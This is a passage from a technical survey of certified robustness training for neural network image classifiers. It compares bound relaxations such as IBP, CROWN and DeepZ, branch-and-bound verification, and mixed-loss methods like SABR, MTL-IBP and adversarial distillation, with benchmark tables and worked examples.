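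Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, applies similar penalties outside robustness. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a complicated function and then use an exact solver to find the input that gives the best output. The solver must run until its bound meets the best output it has found, which takes more than finding the sign of a margin. Tsay penalises the width of the intervals at all hidden neurons, the number of unstable ReLUs, and the gap between the LP bound and the network's actual output at the training points. These penalties shortened solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, and the networks' accuracy was competitive.

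## Choosing the relaxation to train with

Training and certifying with the same relaxation avoids the near-total failures of the cross-tests, but it leaves open which relaxation to use. The tightest relaxation that the computing budget allows is not always the best choice. Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional digit classifier with each of five relaxations and certified each trained network with its own relaxation, at a perturbation radius of 0.3. The loosest relaxation, IBP, gave the highest certified accuracy.

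| Relaxation | Tightness | Accuracy, unaltered images | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |

CROWN-IBP (R) is a form of CROWN that needs less compute because it takes the bounds on the hidden neurons from IBP and runs CROWN's back-substitution only once, from the output.

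The tightness column gives the area-under-the-curve measure described earlier. The radii ran from 0 to 0.07, so a relaxation that certified every image at every radius would score 7. CROWN therefore certified about 48% of images on average, and IBP about 10%. The scores vary by network, but on all eight networks measured, CROWN was the tightest, DeepZ second and IBP the loosest.

Researchers call this result the paradox of certified training. At large radii, IBP came first in five of the study's six combinations of network and dataset, including CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it certified 29.0% and the next best relaxation certified 24.3%. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 points, which is less than the variation in IBP's results between random seeds. The paradox mostly disappears at small radii. For digits at radius 0.1, the five results on the convolutional network were within about two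 points of one another, and on a fully connected network DeepZ certified 92.5% and IBP 89.5%.

The table alone doesn't show whether the tight relaxations produced less robust networks or only networks that are harder to certify. DeepZ's network nearly matches IBP's under attack. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certified every network with the same complete verifier, which uses branch and bound. On a much smaller digit classifier at 0.3, the verifier certified 77.23% after IBP training and 66.69% after CROWN training. Accuracy under attack was almost identical to certified accuracy in both cases, so the CROWN-trained network was less robust.

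### Why suspicion falls on the optimiser

Jovanović and colleagues proved that a tighter relaxation cannot do worse if the optimiser is perfect. Suppose relaxation A certifies every image that B certifies, whatever the network's weights. Then, for a fixed architecture, radius and set of images, the largest share A can certify over all possible weights is at least as large as the largest share B can certify.

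The proof has two steps. First, on the weights that are best for B, A certifies at least as many images as B does. Second, A certifies at least as many images on its own best weights as it does on B's.

hBox and IBP are ordered in this way, and the experiment supplies an example. On the IBP-trained network, hBox also certifies 86.8% of the images, but training against hBox reached only 83.7%. Better weights for hBox therefore exist in the same architecture, and hBox training failed to find them.

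CROWN and DeepZ are not ordered with respect to IBP, so the theorem does not cover them. On the IBP-trained network, CROWN certified 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%. (These figures correct an apparent swap of the two columns in the paper's table.) The theorem would cover a verifier that ran both CROWN and IBP and kept the better bound. The theorem also concerns the certified share of a fixed set of images, while training reduces a loss on different images. Optimisation is the most likely cause of the paradox, but the theorem proves this only for strictly ordered pairs, and only if the difference between training and test is set aside.

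### Bounds that jump

One possible cause is that some bounds change abruptly when a weight changes slightly. Take the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and w as the only weight. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1.

CROWN sets the slope of its lower line from the neuron's range, which here runs from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is between −1 and 0, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, which is exact. If w is between 0 and 1, the slope is 1 and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past zero.

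Suppose training tries to raise the bound, starting from w = 0.1. The gradient is 1, so training increases w, and the bound gets back to 1 only when w reaches 1. Lowering w by 0.1, to 0, would have restored the bound to 1 immediately, but the gradient does not reflect the jump.

hBox jumps where a neuron becomes stable. The function ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) is always 0. For w between −1 and 1, hBox lets each ReLU vary separately between 0 and 1 + w, so its lower bound is −1 − w. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, their formulas cancel, and the bound jumps from almost −2 to 0. Starting from w = 0.9, gradient steps lead away from this nearby solution and towards w = −1, where both neurons are permanently off.

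IBP and DeepZ have no jumps. IBP uses only continuous operations. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), which approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so they change continuously into the formulas for stable neurons.

### Bounds that curve

DeepZ's slope has another drawback. For ReLU(x + w) with the same x, the slope is (1 + w)/2. Multiplying it by the lowest input, w − 1, gives DeepZ's lower bound on the output:

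(w² − 1)/2.

IBP's lower bound is 0 for every w in this range. DeepZ's lower bound is a curve with a minimum of −0.5 at w = 0. Trying to raise this bound during training turns the neuron off if w starts just below 0, and permanently on if w starts just above 0. The next layer computes its slopes from curved bounds like this one, so its bounds are even more complicated.

Jovanović and colleagues call this property sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient and write the final bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, each additional layer of M neurons can multiply the degree by 3M. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP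 (R).

These figures are upper limits, and a high degree doesn't guarantee a rough surface, because most of the terms may be negligible. The study also includes plots in which gradient descent gets stuck on CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds while IBP finds a better solution. The plotted networks were the clearest cases from a random sample, so the plots don't show how often this happens.

### Testing the two causes

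Jovanović and colleagues looked for jumps in the loss during real training by repeatedly drawing a line through the current weights in the direction of the gradient and computing the loss at 500 points along it. They counted a jump wherever the loss changed more than about ten times as much as it did on either side. hBox had many jumps early on and fewer later, as its ReLUs became stable. CROWN had more, because more of its ReLUs stayed unstable. DeepZ was already highly sensitive very early in training.

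A more direct test deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals by an amount that jumped as the weights changed but never exceeded the fixed amount. These versions had different numbers of jumps but were about equally tight. The table gives certified accuracy on the convolutional digit network, averaged over four runs.

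| Largest widening | No jumps | Fewest jumps | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

The last figure is the score of a network that gives the same answer for every image. With small widenings, the jumps were also small and did no harm. With larger widenings, the benefit of a tighter bound outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined training. This is good evidence that discontinuity can cause poor results. The evidence for sensitivity is less direct because no similar experiment varied sensitivity alone.

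They also tried to repair the tight relaxations by combining different upper and lower lines, replacing CROWN's abrupt switch with a gradual one, and taking intermediate bounds from IBP. None of the resulting relaxations trained better than IBP, because improving one property usually worsened another. For example, always using slope 1 for CROWN's lower line removes the switch but creates a new jump where an inactive neuron becomes unstable. Using the same line for inactive neurons too removes that jump but makes the bound much looser. Both versions did worse than the original CROWN.

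### Starting tight and finishing with IBP

The CROWN-IBP training method, introduced in 2020, uses a tight bound for only part of training. The loss starts with the CROWN-IBP (R) bound and gradually shifts to the IBP bound as the radius increases. This may help because IBP's intervals are widest in an untrained network, a problem that the improved starting weights in the previous section also address.

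In Jovanović and colleagues' tests, the gradual switch raised certified accuracy from plain IBP's 74.0% to 77.9% on the fully connected digit network, and from 29.0% to 30.3% on CIFAR-10. On the convolutional digit network it reached 86.6%, slightly below plain IBP's 86.8%. The finished network suits IBP as the verifier, since IBP certified 86.6% and CROWN-IBP (R) certified 78.0%. The method therefore makes IBP training more reliable but doesn't give the final network the benefits of a tighter bound.

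### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues kept the tight bound and smoothed the training loss. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. They also proved that smoothing makes local minima shallower.

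The CROWN example shows the effect. At w = 0.1 the gradient of the bound was 1, pointing away from the jump. With σ = 0.1, the gradient of the averaged bound is

Φ(1) − φ(1)/0.1 = 0.84 − 2.42 = −1.58,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The negative term comes from the jump, so training now lowers w and reaches the better value nearby. The choice of σ matters. On one small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the surface almost flat.

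Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues tried two approximations. One, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), compares the loss with random noise added to the weights to the loss with the same noise subtracted. It repeats this for 128 noise samples and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It never differentiates the bound, so it also works with bounding procedures that are hard to differentiate, such as α-CROWN.

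The table gives certified accuracy for a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. Balauca and colleagues refer to CROWN as DeepPoly, its equivalent.

| Images and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
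| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN does better than IBP in every row, but IBP with ordinary gradients is still the best of the four at the two larger radii. The PGPE runs may also favour CROWN because they started from an adversarially trained network, and CROWN's bounds are far tighter than IBP's on such networks. In a separate test on digits, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and 304 hours of GPU time raised it only to 94.19%.

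The other approximation, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly altered weights. Two samples are enough, so it only doubles the computation per training step. In the one-weight example, however, it would give 0.84 and miss the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not in general recover the gradient of a smoothed discontinuous loss. If RGS helps, it more likely does so by evening out curved regions than by detecting jumps.

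They used RGS on larger networks. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the gain over IBP came from the tighter relaxation rather than from smoothing. On a wider version, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34%, while MTL-IBP, which mixes IBP with an attack and is covered in the next section, reached 56.36%. A seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP reached 63.24%, but training with CROWN is too computationally demanding at that size.

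At 8/255, the same five-layer network reached 29.12% with IBP and 25.25% with CROWN and RGS. Starting RGS from the IBP-trained network gave 29.25%, only 0.13 points better than IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii create so many unstable neurons that a network can't be certified without IBP's strong regularisation.

Training with RGS or PGPE also takes much more compute than IBP. Training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with IBP took one hour on one graphics processor. CROWN with RGS took 2.2 processor-hours per epoch, or about 350 for the full 160 epochs. PGPE would have needed an estimated 48 processor-hours per epoch.

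IBP has remained the usual choice, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes it as the basis of most certified training. The paper shows that IBP's suitability also depends on the architecture. It studies networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. In Mamba and similar models, each number in the state is multiplied by its own non-negative factor, and once IBP has bounded the factors and inputs for each step, repeating the update adds no further looseness. Other models rotate the state, so the axis-aligned box that IBP uses has to grow to contain the rotated box, and this growth accumulates over the steps. In one of the paper's examples, the real state shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 per step while the IBP box grows by a factor of 1.2. Using discs instead of boxes avoids this problem because rotation doesn't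 change a disc's shape or size.

### Which certifiable networks exist

A network with tight interval bounds can in principle be a good classifier, so better optimisation could still improve IBP training. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box in the region. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extended this result to a broad class of other activation functions.

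The way a network computes its function makes the difference. Consider a function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives a range of −1 to 2 for the first network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second. The second network's inner ReLU clips values on one side and its outer ReLU clips them on the other, which keeps the interval from spreading. Baader and colleagues' proof applies the same idea on a larger scale. It cuts the function into thin horizontal slices, builds each slice from small bumps on a grid, and clips the result so that its interval can never exceed the slice's height.

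Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit on IBP in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. If a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's range for some interval strictly between them contains that output. For example, suppose the points −2, 0 and 2 are labelled negative, positive and negative. A network can be robust around each point at every radius below 1, but its output must then be exactly 0 at −1 and at 1. IBP's range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore contains 0, so IBP fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

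This is consistent with the approximation theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, an IBP-certifiable network exists, but no single network can work for all of those radii.

Whether IBP can certify a network also depends on its depth. A network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels. But IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, which is nine points at a radius of 0.5.

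Tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions, as described earlier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* adds that IBP can still be exact for any monotone piecewise-linear function of one input. The triangle relaxation also allows a wider choice of networks than DeepPoly. When a convex function is written as a one-layer network in the natural way, DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 is exact for only one arrangement of the neurons, while the triangle is exact for all of them. The number of arrangements doubles with each additional bend in the function. The paper suggests that training with tighter relaxations could therefore produce better networks if the difficulties with optimisation were overcome.

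The triangle's limits are more serious with two inputs. The earlier example showed that it gives a bound of 1.5 on the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 for one particular network. The expressivity paper proves that no ReLU network computing this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. Near a suitable point where the two numbers are equal, any such network can be simplified to the same one-neuron network without loosening its triangle bounds, and the simplified network's bounds are still inexact.

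Multi-neuron relaxations don't have this limit. Mao and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be expressed by a network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. If the relaxation bounds a network poorly, adding a polynomial number of ReLUs can make the bounds exact without changing the function. They suggest developing training methods for these relaxations.

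None of these theorems shows that training will find the networks. Baader and colleagues state that they prove only existence and provide no training method. Their construction would also be impossibly large for images. Even with only two grid points along each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, the grid would have 2³⁰⁷² points, or about 10⁹²⁵. Smaller certifiable networks may exist, but finding them can be hard. According to Mirman and colleagues, the work on interval universal approximation implies that converting an arbitrary network into a form that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard. Even when suitable weights exist in a network of ordinary size, gradient descent can fail to find them, as happened with hBox training on the digit classifier.

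## Training for a stronger verifier than the one in the training loop

Most of the certified training described so far minimises a loss computed from a sound bound, and the same bound can then certify the network. The leading methods for ReLU networks instead train on a loss that combines an attack with IBP and can fall below the true worst-case loss. They then certify the finished network with branch and bound, which is much tighter than IBP. The certificates are still valid because the proof comes entirely from this final verifier. In CTBENCH, the best of these methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 reached 64.41% certified accuracy and 78.82% ordinary accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 67.49% for plain IBP training.

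### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts from an incomplete verifier. If the verifier's bound is too loose, branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and treats its on and off states as separate cases. That ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

An earlier example computed the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gave an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1. If the margin is 1.2 minus this output, its true minimum is 0.2. Branch and bound proves robustness as follows:

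1. Bound the margin on the whole box. The triangle gives 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which settles nothing.
2. Split the box into the inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂, where the ReLU is on, and those with x₁ ≤ x₂, where it is off.
3. In the first case the ReLU returns x₁ − x₂, so the margin is 1.2 − x₁, which is at least 0.2.
4. In the second case the ReLU returns 0, so the margin is 1.2 − x₂, which is also at least 0.2.
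5. The two cases cover the box and both bounds are positive, so the network is robust.

With more unstable ReLUs, one split may not be enough. In the two-neuron example with the margin 2.7 − z₁ − z₂, the LP bound was −0.3. If the first ReLU is off, the bound rises to 0.7, which proves that case. If it is on, the bound is still −0.3, because at the input (1, 1) the first output is 2 and the second neuron's triangle relaxation still allows an output of 1. Splitting the second ReLU within this case raises the bound to 0.7 in both subcases, so the proof needs three cases rather than four. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every unstable ReLU, but the search drops a case as soon as its bound is positive and stops if it finds an adversarial example.

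The main tools differ in how they bound each case. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) used OVAL, set up to run IBP and CROWN first. If both fail, OVAL tightens the bounds on the unstable ReLUs with α-CROWN and starts splitting, choosing each ReLU by a score that depends on the area of its triangle. It then bounds each case with β-CROWN, a version of CROWN that can use the constraints defining the case. It also runs the network on the input where each linear bound is lowest, since that input may be a real adversarial example. The competition winner α,β-CROWN also combines linear bounds with splitting. MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints, which tighten the bound on each case.

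As with the exact solvers described earlier, unstable ReLUs slow branch and bound down, but cancelling weights do little harm. Training a network for verification by branch and bound therefore doesn't have to remove all the cancellation that makes IBP loose.

### SABR and TAPS

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, computes the IBP loss on a small box within the full one. For each training image, PGD searches the full box for the input with the highest loss. SABR then places a box of radius λε around that input, where λ is between 0 and 1, and moves the small box inwards if it would stick out of the full one. IBP bounds the scores on the small box, and training minimises the resulting cross-entropy. At λ = 1 this is plain IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. The loss is not a sound bound for λ below 1, because the worst input may lie outside the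 small box. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and used λ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at 8/255.

Halving the box can more than halve the width of IBP's intervals. If the interval for a ReLU's weighted sum is centred at −1, the output ranges from 0 to 1 when the radius is 2, but is always 0 when the radius is 1. For an interval centred at 1, the same change reduces the output's width only from 3 to 2. For two neurons of the first kind and one of the second, the total width falls from 5 to 2. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than in proportion to the input width if, at every distance from zero, negative centres are more common than positive ones. Trained networks tend to have more ReLUs off than on, and the effect compounds from layer to layer.

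The smaller box weakens the regularisation but still leaves few enough unstable ReLUs for branch and bound to handle. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's intervals left 1.18% of ReLUs unstable after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR training and 65.5% after adversarial training. SABR training also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than IBP training does. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary loss, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

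SABR's certified accuracy depends on where its small box is placed. On 1,000 test images at 2/255, certified accuracy was 61.0%. Centring the box on the unaltered image reduced this to 27.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 82.5%. Using CROWN-IBP instead of IBP inside the small box reduced certified accuracy from 61.0% to 56.7%, so a tighter relaxation can make training worse here too.

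TAPS uses IBP to compute a box around the outputs of the first part of the network, then runs PGD inside that box to search for the worst input to the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly offset each other. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box. Both methods are slow because they run a separate attack for each class. For training a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues list about 39 hours with STAPS and 5 hours with their own MTL-IBP, though on different hardware.

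### MTL-IBP and the share of IBP in the loss

MTL-IBP adds the two losses together:

L = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. It resembles the mixed loss of Gowal and colleagues, with the attack loss in place of the ordinary loss. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius they also let the attack search a larger box, of radius 4.2/255.

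The attack matters much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. When De Palma and colleagues used the unaltered image instead of the attacked one, and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.24% to 36.09%. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.44% to 33.62%.

An invented example shows what α does. Training on a two-class problem can reach two sets of weights, A and B. With two classes, the loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

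| | Margin under attack | IBP bound on margin | Attack loss | IBP loss | Mixed loss, α = 0.5 | Mixed loss, α = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −6 | 0.13 | 6.00 | 3.06 | 0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

With α = 0.5, B has the lower loss, and with α = 0.004, A does. The preference changes at about α = 0.033.

IBP can certify only B, so anyone who plans to certify with IBP needs the larger α. But if branch and bound can prove that A's margin is at least 1.5, then A is the better network, because B's margin is at most 1, and training with the smaller α produces A. A stronger final verifier permits a smaller IBP share because it can certify weights on which IBP's bound is poor. If the verifier can't certify A either, training with the smaller α produces a network without a certificate. This is why De Palma and colleagues recommend a larger α for less precise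 verifiers, and for large radii, where branch and bound is less effective.

Unlike a low worst-case loss in plain IBP training, a low mixed loss does not prove robustness. For example, at α = 0.004, A has a mixed loss of 0.15 but an IBP bound of −6.

Even a share of 0.4% can influence training, because the IBP loss has no upper limit. When the bound is very negative, the loss nearly equals the bound's magnitude, so at a bound of −1,000 the IBP term would add about 4 to the mixed loss, far more than a typical attack loss. As the bound improves, the attack loss becomes the larger term.

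### The same networks under three verifiers

De Palma and colleagues certified their MTL-IBP networks in three ways. The CROWN column uses the better of CROWN's and IBP's bounds.

| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 99.25% | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.80% | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
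| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.11% | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.35% | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 37.56% | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier in the training loop certifies none of the test set, while branch and bound certifies almost two-thirds of it. At 8/255, where the loss is half IBP, the three results differ by at most one percentage point.

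With CROWN as the final verifier, the 2/255 network's certified accuracy is 51.35%, slightly below the 52.85% that Shi and colleagues' IBP-trained network reached with IBP as the verifier. The 2/255 network's ordinary accuracy is 13 points higher, but at this value of α, its gain in certified accuracy depends on branch and bound.

A stronger verifier raises certified accuracy much less for a network trained with plain IBP. When Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on Shi and colleagues' network for 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 34.97% to 35.30%. Accuracy under attack was 35.43%, so almost no robustness remained unproved. The gains at 2/255 therefore come from changing the training and the verifier together.

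Networks trained for a stronger verifier can also have much looser IBP bounds. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues found a tightness ratio of 0.803 after IBP training and 0.182 after SABR training. The SABR-trained network had a certified accuracy of 57.7%.

Reducing the IBP share eventually makes the network too hard to certify. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125. At λ = 1, IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB gave similar results. As λ fell, the fraction certified by IBP dropped quickly and DeepPoly's dropped more slowly, while MN-BaB's rose and then fell. In a later test by De Palma and colleagues at 2/255, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.003 raised ordinary accuracy from 79.69% to 81.48% but lowered certified accuracy from 63.33% to 60.01%.

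### Why the mixed losses work

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success to a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss. On a small digit classifier, SABR's estimate was usually closer to an exact solver's result than the estimates from IBP or a strong PGD attack, although it often missed the true worst case.

De Palma and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. On larger networks, they approximated the worst-case loss using branch and bound, with 15 seconds for each rival class. The networks with the lowest sum of ordinary and worst-case loss were not always those whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound value. Their training losses were above that value at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. SABR also worked well when its attack searched a box of radius 4.2/255, which meant that the small box could lie entirely outside the region to be certified.

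They argue instead that a loss needs one adjustable parameter, α, that moves it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. They call such losses expressive. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all qualify. CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses and reached 63.78% at 2/255. The similar results suggest that the form of the mixture matters less than the value of α. Matching the worst-case loss as closely as possible is therefore a poor way to choose α.

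### Retuning the methods

Published comparisons usually give one setting per method, so a method can appear better because its designers tuned it more carefully. For example, Müller and colleagues reported an ordinary accuracy of 28.85% and a certified accuracy of 20.46% for SABR on TinyImageNet. De Palma and colleagues reached 38.68% and 25.85% with the same method by reducing λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and increasing the penalty on large weights.

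CTBENCH brought the methods into one code library and tuned each by grid search only for high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the settings where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark, scored them with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and then ran α,β-CROWN on the best. The table shows the settings they compared with CTBENCH's. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

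| Method | 2/255, CTBENCH | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBENCH | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

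CTBENCH's figures for the better of TAPS and STAPS were 77.05 / 64.21 and 49.96 / 35.25.

Much of the apparent progress since CROWN-IBP came from tuning. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP at radius 2/255 by 7.3 points in certified accuracy and 11.2 in ordinary accuracy before retuning, but by only about 3.6 points in each afterward. It still led plain IBP at this radius by 8.6 points in certified accuracy and 10.7 in ordinary accuracy.

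At 8/255, all four methods contributed settings to the combined Pareto front, and their certified accuracies in the table differ by little more than a point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The certified accuracy limit of about 35% applies to ordinary ReLU networks. SortNet uses an architecture whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. It reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 56.94%.

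CROWN-IBP also did best with different settings at the two radii, keeping some of the linear bound in the loss until the end of training at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. For plain IBP, Kaulen and colleagues got better results by giving the ordinary loss more weight for longer, a practice that later work had dropped.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test images. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, and every method's front was worse. Part of the drop may be due to training on fewer images, if that fifth was left out of training.

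### Learning from a robust teacher

The highest certified accuracies published for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at these radii come from a variation on MTL-IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher network adversarially. They then train a second network, the student, with the loss

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α × (IBP loss),

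where x is the unaltered image and x_adv is the input that PGD finds against the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The student thus learns to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. The method, AD-CERT, uses α = 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

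The first term replaces the correct label with the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the term is lowest when the student's scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With an ordinary label, the attack loss would keep falling as the difference grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother, but they don't test this explanation separately.

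| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The certified accuracies of the adversarially trained teachers come from only ten images each, as they do for such networks in CTBENCH. The students' certified accuracy is close to their accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise it by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255, and any larger gain would have to come from training.

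AD-CERT's lead over the retuned MTL-IBP is small. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 0.54 points higher and its ordinary accuracy is 0.66 points lower. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy, 30.67% against 28.19%, and nearly the same ordinary accuracy. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method that copies the teacher's internal features, reported 81.55% ordinary and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255. Melis and colleagues obtained only 59.80% certified accuracy when they ran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's teacher and settings. The 5.4-point gap in that comparison probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, since they didn't tune CC-DIST separately.

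### Tuning against the final verifier

The best IBP share depends on the final verifier, so the person tuning the share should score each trained network with that verifier. Branch and bound is usually too slow to run on hundreds of networks, but a score that is faster to compute can replace it during the search if both rank the networks in nearly the same order.

Kaulen and colleagues checked this for CROWN by measuring the rank correlation between its certified accuracies and α,β-CROWN's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correlation was between 0.84 and 1 for all four methods. At 2/255, it was 0.85 for CROWN-IBP, 0.74 for IBP, 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP. Each figure covers at most 13 networks, all from the front, where small differences can change the order. Even so, CROWN was least reliable for MTL-IBP at the small radius, where branch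 and bound had certified 12 points more than CROWN on De Palma and colleagues' network. In that setting, CROWN can be used to shortlist networks, but the final choice should be based on branch and bound.

Branch and bound with a shorter time limit is a better substitute. Reducing the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and cut the time to verify the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. IBP's own certified accuracy would be useless for scoring these networks, since it can be zero for a good one. Attack accuracy can make a network look better than it is. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, it kept rising as the box shrank, even after MN-BaB had begun to certify fewer images.

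## Choosing a training and verification pair and checking the result

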